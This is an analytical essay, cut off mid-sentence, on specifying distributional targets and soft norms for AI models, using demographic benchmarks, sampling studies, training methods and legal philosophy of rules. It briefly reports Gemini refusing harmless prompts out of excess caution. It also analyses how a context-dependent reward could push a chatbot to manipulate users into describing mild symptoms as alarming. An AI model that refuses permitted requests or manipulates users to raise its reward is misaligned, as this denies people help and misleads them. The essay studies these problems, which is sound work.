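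One argument against modelling invented characters on current job holders by default is that the workforce reflects differences in education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Labour statistics record the combined result of these causes but do not show which of them, if any, should determine who appears in fiction. A story can also describe a chief executive's work accurately without matching the demographics of real chief executives.

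A defender of *occupational realism*, the view that characters in a job should resemble the people who hold it, can start by pointing out that "a CEO in the United States" could just as naturally mean someone from the group of American chief executives. Zheng and colleagues concede that the wording doesn't entail their interpretation, which they adopt as a premise.

The realist can also reply that resident populations are products of history, including borders, migration and citizenship law. Zheng and colleagues agree, but distinguish the two groups by how each relates to the purpose of the fiction. Their argument therefore rests mostly on their reading of the prompt, because an unjust history would count against both sets of statistics. They also accept that reproducing the composition of a workforce doesn't mean endorsing its causes. For example, a novelist may want few women in her fictional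 boardroom because she is writing about their exclusion.

Giving every job the same target causes problems for attributes the benchmark doesn't cover. If an evaluator applied the rule to age, some invented chief executives would be children. The framework allows her to exclude children by arguing that age is relevant to who can do the job, but the realist can then ask why other facts about who does the job don't matter.

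The US labour table behind the 33.0% breaks occupations down by sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, so it gives occupational realism no target for religion or sexual orientation. A realist must also decide whether "CEO" means the head of any company or only of a large one, since the share of women may differ between the two.

Realism doesn't justify what the models do now, either. Zheng and colleagues compared US stories whose prompts did not mention gender with figures for the workforce and the resident population. Averaged over the six roles, every model was farther from the workforce (0.214 to 0.325) than from the resident population (0.153 to 0.276). A model that makes every nurse and every engineer a woman comes close to the real workforce for nurses but is far from it for engineers.

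A country's residents are a reasonable default when a story prompt states no purpose, but only if one accepts that the fiction should represent the country. A request for a simulation of the workforce or a realistic picture of a profession is a good reason to use job holders instead.

### Equal shares, real-world shares and tolerance bands

Researchers who study image generators face the same choice. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) surveyed papers from 2022 to 2025 and found two common standards for who should appear. *Demographic parity* requires an equal share for every group, regardless of its real share. *Proportional representation* requires the shares found in census or labour data. In one study that used the second standard, the images for only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

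Smith and colleagues found that the papers mostly don't defend their targets. They object to treating either standard as fair by definition, partly because a generator can produce a perfect 50/50 split and still depict one group badly. They also mention user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group really is. This evidence doesn't clearly favour either standard, because pictures with equal numbers of male and female chief executives might make viewers think women have already reached equality, while pictures that match the workforce might make the current imbalance seem natural.

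Papers also often omit a *tolerance band*, the range around a target that still counts as acceptable. Without one, researchers can present any move toward the target as success, and readers can't tell whether two papers hold models to the same standard. Smith and colleagues accept a target without a tolerance band for exploratory work, but want an explicit pass mark that allows for sampling error whenever someone claims that a model is fair.

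An acceptable range suits vague preferences, but setting one still requires choosing a population. With a margin of five percentage points, the acceptable share of women among invented US chief executives is 28% to 38% if the characters should resemble people who hold the job, and 44.8% to 54.8% if they should resemble residents. The two ranges overlap only if the margin is at least 8.4 points.

The sample also has to be large enough for the margin allowed. If each character a model writes has a 50% chance of being a woman, the share of women in a sample of 30 will be more than five percentage points away from 50% in about 58% of tests.

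### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini chatbot shows what can happen when a developer wants variety but does not specify where it applies. In February 2024, Google paused the chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes historically inaccurate images that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people.

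Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google had tuned it to show "a range of people" for prompts such as football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for a particular kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

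Raghavan does not give a proportion for "a range", and the failure he describes would have occurred with any fixed proportion. The people who were there are a more relevant comparison for a historical scene, so the target has to change with the prompt. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised remedies including updated product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing.

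### Asking the user for the target

Developers could also leave the choice to users. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system for image generators in which the user can ask for equal shares, statistics for a particular place, or their own figures. If the user wants statistics, GPT-4o returns proportions with sources and a confidence estimate. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the images among these prompts. If a group's target is 20%, for example, its prompt is used for ten images in a batch of 50. The image model doesn't need retraining, because the system sets the proportions by choosing how many images to generate from each prompt.

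Nizam and Davis tested this on 30 occupations, using a six-point scale of skin types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). In one version of Stable Diffusion, type II made up 69% of the original images for high-status jobs such as doctor and judge, and types V and VI together made up less than 2%. When the researchers asked for equal shares, type II fell to 27%, and types V and VI together rose to 30%.

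The remaining error is the sum of the squared differences between one third and the shares of images showing light, medium and dark skin. A set with only one skin tone would score 0.667. Across all 30 occupations, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.030, and in three other image models it fell by more than two thirds on average. Two earlier methods for increasing diversity, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, scored 0.378 and 0.335, worse than the original prompts, because they produced mostly dark-skinned people.

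These results show that the system can bring images close to equal shares of skin tone, but they provide less evidence that it can match targets based on statistics. Labour data use racial categories, which don't correspond one-to-one with skin tones, so the researchers could only check whether the images moved in the expected direction. In one test, they asked for 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people in high-status jobs, and 86% of the images had the darkest skin type.

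Letting users choose also leaves some judgements to the researchers. Nizam and Davis offer occupational statistics as a possible target, but for "a person suspected of a crime" they reject arrest records because these reflect factors such as policing. Zheng and colleagues make a similar objection to occupational statistics. Even for "equal shares", the result depends on which groups GPT-4o lists.

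The paper includes no user study and leaves how people would specify targets in practice to future work. Someone who wants "a mix of people" may have no percentages to enter. By default, the experiments used worldwide statistics from GPT-4o where it could supply them with enough confidence, and equal shares of the six skin types where it could not.

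## Can a model supply the missing distribution and then follow it?

A developer could also let the language model choose the percentages. If someone asked for stories with "mostly adults", the model would have to put a number on "mostly", extend that number to a full distribution over kinds of character, and then write stories in those proportions. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, with very different results.

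### Reading the words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a whole number between 0 and 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled.

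On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and came very close to the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other figures were somewhat higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", the word people disagree on most, at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Negative words such as "unlikely" may be slightly more inflated than positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and the researchers call it suggestive. The models' answers were also more symmetrical, since their figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, while the human averages add up to 85.

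To check for consistency, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stands for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error from answering 50 every time. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier, but it did not remove the upward shift and introduced some new errors. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its figure for "impossible", it sometimes answered 50% and at least once 90%.

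*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results, since it reports that "very likely" corresponds to a probability of 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for people. But the 0.355 reflects how reliable GPT-4o's answers were when it used the phrase, not how it interprets the phrase in someone else's instruction. The researchers had GPT-4o answer science questions and express its confidence in words, then fitted a value to each expression so that the values best predicted which answers were correct. The fitted values also look coarse, since "confident", "positive" and "sure" all came out at exactly 0.839.

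The larger models can therefore make a reasonable first guess at what people mean on average, though not necessarily at what the person typing means. Petridis and colleagues also tested the expressions on their own and did not include "mostly". In earlier work they cite, by Belem and colleagues, models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement the models rated as true. People showed the same bias, but much less of it. A model's reading of "mostly adults" could likewise depend on how many adults it expects in that kind of story.

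### Writing out a distribution

Putting a number on "mostly" fixes one option's share but doesn't determine how the rest is divided among the others. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to write out whole distributions. In the main experiment, the prompt described a traveller, named a departure airport and listed 300 US airports. The model then had to assign probabilities to the possible destinations. Other prompts concerned restaurants and household products.

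Each model was fairly consistent with itself. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the five most probable destinations were identical in 36 of 74 comparisons between runs, and most of the remaining variation was among improbable destinations. Rewording the prompt or shuffling the list of airports made little difference.

Switching to another model changed the distribution much more. Across 20 descriptions of travellers, the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models never produced the same top five destinations and had the same top destination only 30% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the content of the prompt, such as by adding a traveller or altering their age or education, shifted the distribution by 0.13 to 0.33. These ranges are closer than they look, because the uncertainty ranges for the difference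 between the two larger Llama models and for the largest prompt effects overlap. Differences between model sizes were smaller within the Qwen and Mistral families (0.14 to 0.28), but those figures come from a single prompt, and the Llama figures fall to between 0.17 and 0.33 when measured the same way.

If a developer lets the model fill in the proportions, replacing the model may change the target even when the user's request stays the same. A model can give the same wrong distribution every time, and Huang and colleagues did not compare the distributions with real travellers' preferences, so their results don't show which model, if any, was right.

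*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o could estimate the US public's answers to 100 survey questions. The average total variation distance between the estimates and the actual results was 0.22, so about 22% of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the actual results. This is a useful approximation, but it depends on having a recorded fact to approximate, and no survey records what a particular writer wants when she asks for varied characters.

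### Describing and sampling

Once the distribution exists, the model has to follow it, and models have long been poor at this. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three chat models for an English first name "chosen completely at random". One, Gemma, answered "Anya" about 40% of the time. To measure the error, the researchers needed a target distribution, but they were unsure whether all names should be equally likely or should be as common as they are among actual babies. They chose the names of babies born in the US in 2022, which they called only a reasonable baseline. After training on a sample of 200 such names, Llama-2 produced 490 different names in 1,000 answers, up from 129. A sample of 1,000 names from the birth records contained 714 different ones.

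Jang and colleagues put the percentages in the prompt, which left no doubt about the target. They called GPT-4o 200 times for each target, asking for one answer each time.

| Target in the prompt | Share of each answer, rounded |
|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

In the third row, GPT-4o followed the pointwise preference, never giving the three forbidden answers, but ignored the distributional preference for an even split between the other two. The percentages did affect the output, because the single answer changed from A to B when the researchers swapped the two shares. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

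A higher temperature would not solve this. For some targets, the log-probabilities of the two leading answers differed by more than 14. Temperature divides that difference. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be around 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues also tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, and the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 for each. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single call, as probabilities or as a list of examples, the distance was 0.03. But the prompt already contained the target, so GPT-4o had to do little more than copy it.

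A weaker model can also fail to describe the distribution accurately. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on standard distributions such as the binomial. For five of six types, the model named the type and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But the probabilities it wrote out were as far from the target as its samples, with a median distance of 0.71.

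The difficulty in sampling seems to come largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the distance grew at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Further pretraining on text without instructions did not have this effect on Qwen. Each base model also failed on two of the five targets. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the models in the comparison are small, so these figures may not hold for the newest systems.

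When there are only a few known categories, a developer can avoid the problem by letting an ordinary program make the random choice. The model writes down "80% adults" once, and before each story the program draws "adult" or "child" and adds the result to the prompt. Nizam and Davis's image system also sets proportions outside the model. The method doesn't work as well for a request such as "vary the plots", because somebody would first have to list the plots.

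### Training a model to follow the numbers

Arabi and colleagues changed the model's own probabilities. In training, each prompt describes the target, a distribution p over a finite set of outcomes, and asks for one draw. The model therefore does not choose the target, despite the paper's title. The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more probable and those with rewards below it less probable.

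The simplest reward would score how well the whole group matches the target. But every answer would then have the same reward as the group average, and the subtraction would leave zero for all of them. Arabi and colleagues instead use a *witness advantage*, which compares each answer with the rest of the group:

A = 2 [p(x) − p̂(x)]

Here x is the outcome of the answer, p(x) is its target probability and p̂(x) is its share among the other answers in the group.

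Suppose the target is 80% adults, and a group of eleven characters contains six adults and five children. For each adult, five of the other ten characters are adults, so the reward is 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. For each child, four of the other ten are children, so the reward is 2(0.2 − 0.4) = −0.4. The group average is about 0.15, and subtracting it leaves about +0.45 for each adult and −0.55 for each child. Training therefore makes adults more likely.

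Before the subtraction, the expected update follows the downward gradient of

Σ [π(x) − p(x)]²

This sum is zero only when the policy's shares equal the target's. The formula for A comes from the derivative of each term, which contains the factor 2[π(x) − p(x)], with p̂(x) used as an estimate of π(x). Subtracting the group average slightly biases the policy towards fewer outcomes. With the groups of 64 that the researchers used, this moves the best policy by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

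The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome's share of the other 63 is either zero or at least 1.6%. If its target is 0.1%, a reward based only on whether the outcome is too rare or too common would depend on whether it had appeared among those 63. On targets with many rare outcomes, the median distance was 0.60 with that simpler reward and 0.10 with the full version.

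Arabi and colleagues then tested the model on 100 targets from five types of distribution that it had not seen in training. The error in the table is the median total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

| Method | Sampling error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
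| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Training removed about a third of the model's error on these unfamiliar types and 79% of its error on most of the targets it had practised. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

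Another experiment comes closer to a vague request. The researchers trained the model on draws from urns and on the answers that people in different countries gave to opinion questions. They then removed the percentages from the test prompts, so the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%, though it also lowered the general knowledge test score by 2.1 percentage points. Unlike a request for "mostly adults", both tasks have a correct distribution to infer, because one can count the balls or look up the survey.

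The method also requires a list of possible outcomes. Arabi and colleagues suggest extending it to free text by representing the target with example responses and measuring how similar other texts are to them. Someone would then have to choose the examples and the measure of similarity.

### Setting shares for perspectives

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied what happens when training favours one side of a disagreement. They trained copies of three models towards one side or the other of six cultural dimensions, using questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. They use the term *default collapse* for when a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. With supervised training, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions.

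With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. Users normally get around a bad default by asking for something else, so this loss would leave them with few options. In most failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer belonged to the requested side. Briefly training Llama-3.1 to recognize this raised its success at following either side from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. The researchers made the training one-sided on purpose and do not claim to describe deployed models.

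To prevent default collapse, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify a target share for each perspective. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the policy's shares within a chosen KL divergence of the target. They prove that the best policy keeps RLHF's proportions among the responses within each perspective and changes only how often each perspective appears. That share is proportional to

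(share under RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the developer tightens the constraint. If RLHF gives one of two perspectives 99% and the target is an even split, that perspective ends up with about 91% at w = 0.5 and 61% at w = 0.9. The developer thus has to decide how strictly to enforce the target as well as what it should be.

In the practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, one language model selects prompts about a given dimension and a second rates the stance of each response. Training pools the ratings across those prompts and compares their distribution with the target. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider an overall target more natural than varying the answer to a single question, but a user who asked such a model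 the same question several times would see no variety. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the stances closer to the target while raising the reward on a different dimension. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets to future work.

*Group Distributional Preference Optimization* (GDPO; Yao and colleagues, 2025) also needs a target from outside the model. The model first draws a belief and then writes a response that fits it. Training matches the frequencies of the beliefs to a given distribution and uses preference comparisons to improve the responses for each belief. The training data must therefore show which belief each response expresses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that "many real-world preference datasets lack such explicitly stated beliefs" (quoted by Dierking and colleagues). If a dataset records only that response A was preferred to response B, somebody has to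 add the beliefs before GDPO can use it.

### Consistent with the wrong target

Suppose the writer who asked for "mostly adults" would want 90% if she thought about it, and three models respond to her request as follows:

| Model | Share it states | Share it writes | Distance from its own statement | Distance from what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 10 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 30 points |
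| C | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 2 points |

A test of whether models sample from the distributions they state would give A and B perfect scores and fail C, although C's stories suit her best. Training C to match its stated figure would make it worse for her. The test doesn't use the 90%, so a model can score perfectly by being consistent, even if its distribution isn't the one she wanted.

Consistency has a practical benefit. If a model states "80% adults" before it writes anything, the writer can object and give her own figure, which a consistent model will then follow. The target then comes from her, provided she has a figure in mind.

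## Why are soft norms hard to write as formulas?

Suppose a company tells its chatbot to "usually refer medical questions to a doctor". This is a *soft norm*, one that guides conduct without requiring the same act in every case. The company may not have had a percentage in mind, though it could take one, such as 80%, from the studies of what number people attach to "usually" and train the chatbot to match it. The instruction has at least four readings, each with its own formula.

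### Four readings of "usually"

On the *frequency* reading, "usually" describes a share of replies. Let π(refer | x) be the probability that the policy refers question x to a doctor, and let E average over all the medical questions people ask. The norm is then a moment constraint:

E[π(refer | x)] = 0.8

On the *default* reading, the chatbot refers every medical question unless something about it makes an exception:

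refer(x) unless exception(x)

This rule contains no percentage. How often the chatbot refers people depends on how many exceptions come up.

On the *weight* reading, referral competes with other aims. Let s(x) be the seriousness of the question, from 0 to 1, and c(x) the cost of a referral to the user in time, money and delay. The chatbot refers when

w s(x) > c(x)

where w sets how much the company cares about referral.

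The *degree* reading treats referral as something a reply can do more or less of. "See a doctor if it lasts another week" is a weaker referral than "call an ambulance". If g(y) rates the strength of the referral in reply y from 0 to 1, the chatbot should choose the reply that minimises

[g(y) − s(x)]²

The table applies three of the readings to invented cases, with trivial questions as the only exception to the default. It leaves out the frequency reading because that reading doesn't determine what to do for any single question.

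| Question | s(x) | c(x) | Default | Weight, w = 2 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain for an hour | 0.9 | 0.2 | Refer | Refer (1.8 > 0.2) | Strong referral |
| Paper cut | 0.02 | 0.2 | Don't refer | Don't refer (0.04 < 0.2) | Hardly any |
| Lasting cough, nearest doctor a day away | 0.4 | 1.0 | Refer | Don't refer (0.8 < 1.0) | Moderate referral |

The readings give different results for the cough. Distance from a doctor is not a listed exception, so under the default reading the chatbot still refers the person to a doctor. Under the weight reading it does not, because the long journey outweighs a moderate risk. If the company raised w to 3, the chatbot would make the referral under that reading too.

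The readings also give different results when circumstances change. Suppose 80% of the questions are serious at first, but the share falls to 30% after the company advertises to parents of small children. Under the default reading, the chatbot would now refer 30% of questions. It would follow the norm every time, even though it would no longer usually refer people. To keep referring 80% of questions, it would have to refer at least 50 of every 70 trivial ones. If a free telephone clinic opened, the weight reading would lead to more referrals because the cost of a referral had fallen, while the default would stay the same.

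### Three policies with the same share

Return to the original mix, in which 80% of questions are serious. A *random* policy refers each question with probability 0.8, whatever it is about. A *selective* policy refers every serious question and no trivial one. An *inverted* policy refers every trivial question and three quarters of the serious ones. In 1,000 questions, on average:

| Policy | Serious questions referred, of 800 | Trivial questions referred, of 200 | Overall share |
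|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Selective | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Inverted | 600 | 200 | 80% |

A divergence that compares only the overall share with a target of 80% is zero for all three policies, and so is its gradient. The random policy leaves 160 serious questions without a referral and the inverted policy leaves 200, but neither number affects the objective.

To separate the policies, an engineer has to compare them with the target case by case and then average. If the selective policy is the target p, the forward KL of the random policy is

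0.8 × ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.2) ≈ 0.500 nats

The first term comes from the serious questions, which the target always refers and the random policy refers 80% of the time. The second comes from the trivial questions, which the target never refers and the random policy leaves alone 20% of the time. The total equals the entropy of an 80/20 split. Knowing how serious a question is lets you predict with certainty whether the chatbot will refer it under the selective policy, but doesn't help you predict this under the random policy.

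The reverse KL is infinite because the random policy sometimes takes actions the target never takes. If the target allowed one mistake in a hundred in each kind of case, the reverse KL would be about 0.98 nats.

The least-change rule described earlier does not rule out the random policy. If the base model refers 40% of serious questions and 40% of trivial ones, the closest distribution with an overall referral share of 80% is the random policy, because the rule raises the probability of every referral by the same factor.

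The norm therefore has to specify which circumstances matter, and seriousness won't be the only one. Suppose one serious question in ten comes from somebody who saw a doctor that morning and wants the diagnosis explained. A policy that refers a random 90% of serious questions and no trivial ones matches the correct shares for both kinds. When the engineer adds the recent visit to her list of circumstances, the policy's forward KL rises from zero to 0.8 × 0.325, or 0.260 nats. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances give more than a million combinations, and each needs its own probability of referral.

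### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

The list of relevant circumstances is hard to manage because it usually has no end. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but people can doubt whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of rules *open texture*. The term "medical question" has it too. A question about chest pain clearly counts, but it is unclear whether a question about a dog's medicine, a marathon diet or the poison in a detective novel does.

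Better definitions would remove some of these doubts, but Hart argues that lawmakers shouldn't want a rule that settles every case in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. Whoever wrote the park rule had decided that quiet mattered more than motorists' convenience, but not whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, because that case had never occurred to them. When the case arises, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

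A company that writes a referral norm probably pictures a worried person at home with a doctor nearby. It has no view yet about a sailor three days from port or a patient who has already had three conflicting opinions, so there is no complete list of exceptions for an engineer to discover. But the objective requires a value of p(refer | x) for each of these people before training starts. Hart wrote that strict rules settle issues "in advance, but also in the dark", and the same is true of setting this value.

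He still sees a use for rules where a fact matters so much that few circumstances could outweigh it. The law can therefore have a rule against killing, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. Elsewhere it relies on a variable standard such as "reasonable care". Drivers should normally stop, look and listen at a crossing, but that may be the wrong precaution when a passenger is bleeding to death. Similarly, the company could write a strict rule for signs of a stroke, where almost nothing counts against a referral. Coughs and sore backs are harder because the right reply depends on several facts, none of which dominates.

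The American legal theorist Lon Fuller objected to the idea that clear cases are clear because of what words mean. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, he imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who fell asleep upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, yet a judge who fines the other man seems faithful to the law, whose purpose is to stop people from using stations as bedrooms. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as holding that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

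Fuller's point applies to training a classifier to recognise serious questions. A nursing student who asks for the symptoms of a heart attack uses the same words as a frightened patient, but referring the student to a doctor would serve no purpose. An engineer who knows the purpose of referrals can work out exceptions that nobody listed. However, a purpose such as "protect people's health" is itself a general phrase that clearly applies in some cases, while in others it is unclear whether it applies.

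### Defaults and their exceptions

Logicians have developed a notation for rules with exceptions. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more premises. *Defeasible* reasoning lacks this property, because new information can make a conclusion unwarranted. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, gives medical diagnosis as one example. The computer scientist Ray Reiter published a well-known system for such reasoning in 1980. His *default rules*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with what one knows. The referral norm becomes

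medical(x) : refer(x) / refer(x)

The condition stands before the colon, the assumption that must be consistent with everything known stands after it, and the conclusion follows the slash. A separate rule adds an exception:

trivial(x) → not refer(x)

If the only information available is that a question is medical, the chatbot makes a referral. Adding the fact that the question is about a paper cut makes referral inconsistent with the available information, so the default no longer applies. The company can add more exceptions without rewriting the default. In a legal example from Antoniou, the default is a German rule on expelling foreigners who commit crimes, and political refugees are an exception.

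Another of his examples shows most clearly how a default differs from a frequency. Courts presume an accused person innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default would be just as sound if most people who came to trial were guilty, since it concerns how to treat someone in the absence of evidence. Similarly, a company could want its chatbot to refer people by default even if it expected exceptions in most conversations. Setting a target share of referrals, whether 80% or any other figure, would misrepresent that preference.

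Default rules tell the chatbot what to do when it doesn't know whether an exception applies, as is normal with short messages, but the exceptions still have to be listed. Two defaults can conflict. Suppose the company also tells the chatbot to answer teachers' questions directly, and a biology teacher asks about a rash. Unless one rule has priority, Reiter's logic allows either conclusion and doesn't assign them probabilities. An engineer who wanted a target distribution would therefore have to decide how often the chatbot should refer the teacher.

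### Reasons that should not count

A default differs from a weight, even though a heavy enough weight also leads to referral in nearly every case. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a distinction that helps explain the difference. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains that, for Raz, some obligations combine an ordinary reason to act with an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch shouldn't reopen the question because she would now rather read, but she may break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs help. An obligation therefore need not be an especially strong reason, and other considerations can defeat it.

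Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a lump, and the case for referring her to a doctor has a weight of 6. One reason against referring her is that a visit would take half her day, which has a weight of 3. Another is that she would enjoy the conversation more if the chatbot just answered, which would help the company keep her as a customer and has a weight of 4. On the weight reading, the reasons against total 7, which is more than 6, so the chatbot answers directly. If the norm excludes pleasing the customer as a reason, only the 3 remains and the chatbot refers her. It still wouldn't refer a user who was writing from a hospital bed, because the norm doesn't exclude already being in hospital as a reason, and that reason would easily outweigh the 6.

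An engineer could reproduce this by giving the excluded reason zero weight in the decision about referral, which is the only decision the exclusion applies to. Pleasing the customer may still be a good reason to choose a friendly tone in the same reply, so a single weight for the whole reply cannot be right for both decisions.

Raz's idea also concerns why someone acts, which a distribution over outputs doesn't show. One chatbot might refer people to a doctor because they need one, and another because a clinic pays for each referral. If both give the same replies to every question, the divergence between them is zero. Their replies would differ only if something changed, for example if the payments stopped.

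The idea of exclusionary reasons is contested. Some philosophers argue that people cannot choose which of their reasons to act on, and others that it is unreasonable to ignore a valid reason completely. Another group of critics holds that exclusionary reasons are just ordinary reasons. If so, a sufficiently detailed system of weights might be enough to represent them.

Immanuel Kant distinguished between perfect and imperfect duties. A *perfect duty*, such as repaying a debt, requires a particular act, while an *imperfect duty*, such as helping others, requires people to adopt an aim but leaves them some choice about when, how and how much to act on it. If the referral norm is like an imperfect duty, a chatbot doesn't violate it by leaving out a referral for a mildly stiff neck, though one that never referred anybody clearly would. The norm then resembles a distributional preference, but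 a policy can meet a quota without serving the norm's aim. The random policy meets the 80% quota but is as likely to refer someone to a doctor for a paper cut as for chest pain.

### What a single score leaves out

Instead of writing the norm down, developers could have annotators compare replies to many medical questions and train a reward model to learn the exceptions from their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to describe such methods as learning basic preferences, because preferences derive from values and norms. An annotator who prefers a referral for chest pain and a direct answer for a paper cut is applying a standard of good assistance. In RLHF, annotators typically judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than simply report what they would enjoy as users, so their preferences are evidence about those standards.

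A record of choices can fit many norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may value apples more, but a function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence explains her purchases just as well. Hart describes a similar problem with teaching by example. A boy who watches his father take off his hat in church has to work out whether the choice of hand or the speed matters. A model that sees ten referrals followed by two direct answers likewise needs some idea of which differences between the questions are relevant. The boy can usually rely on common sense, and a pretrained language model may have absorbed much of it from text, so the problem is less severe in practice than in theory.

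Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a scalar reward, a single number for each step, loses structure that norms have. The usual formula adds the rewards for each state s and action a over time:

U = Σ R(s_t, a_t)

Such a sum cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise unless each state includes everything relevant that happened before. When the chatbot tells someone on Monday to come back on Friday if the fever persists, a good reply on Friday depends on what it said on Monday. This is a minor difficulty within one conversation, because the model's input normally contains the earlier messages, but it is more serious across separate conversations. Using a single number also puts every pair of values on one scale, even when a person considers them incomparable.

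The paper already answers much of this critique. It accepts scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade their values against one another. It also discusses rewards that depend on the context, R(s, c), which can easily separate the selective policy from the random and inverted ones. One such reward gives one point for referring a serious question or answering a trivial one directly, and none otherwise. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a base model that refers half of the questions of each kind, the RLHF target refers 99.995% of serious questions and 0.005% of trivial ones. So a scalar reward can represent the selective policy, provided that someone has identified seriousness as the relevant circumstance.

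A context-dependent reward can give a system that plans across contexts an incentive to manipulate the context. Suppose that good replies earn 1 point for serious questions but only 0.7 for trivial ones, perhaps because annotators find advice about trivial complaints less impressive. A system that maximises its total reward then gains 0.3 points whenever it persuades someone to describe a mild headache in alarming terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this incentive and propose that such a system should have no preference between sequences of contexts, only between ways of acting within a given sequence. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, but they consider the risk smaller for systems with a limited scope.

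Constraints recover another part of the structure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention keeping separate scores for separate values and then maximising some of them while the others stay within a required range. For the chatbot, h(y) could measure how useful a reply is, with the objective

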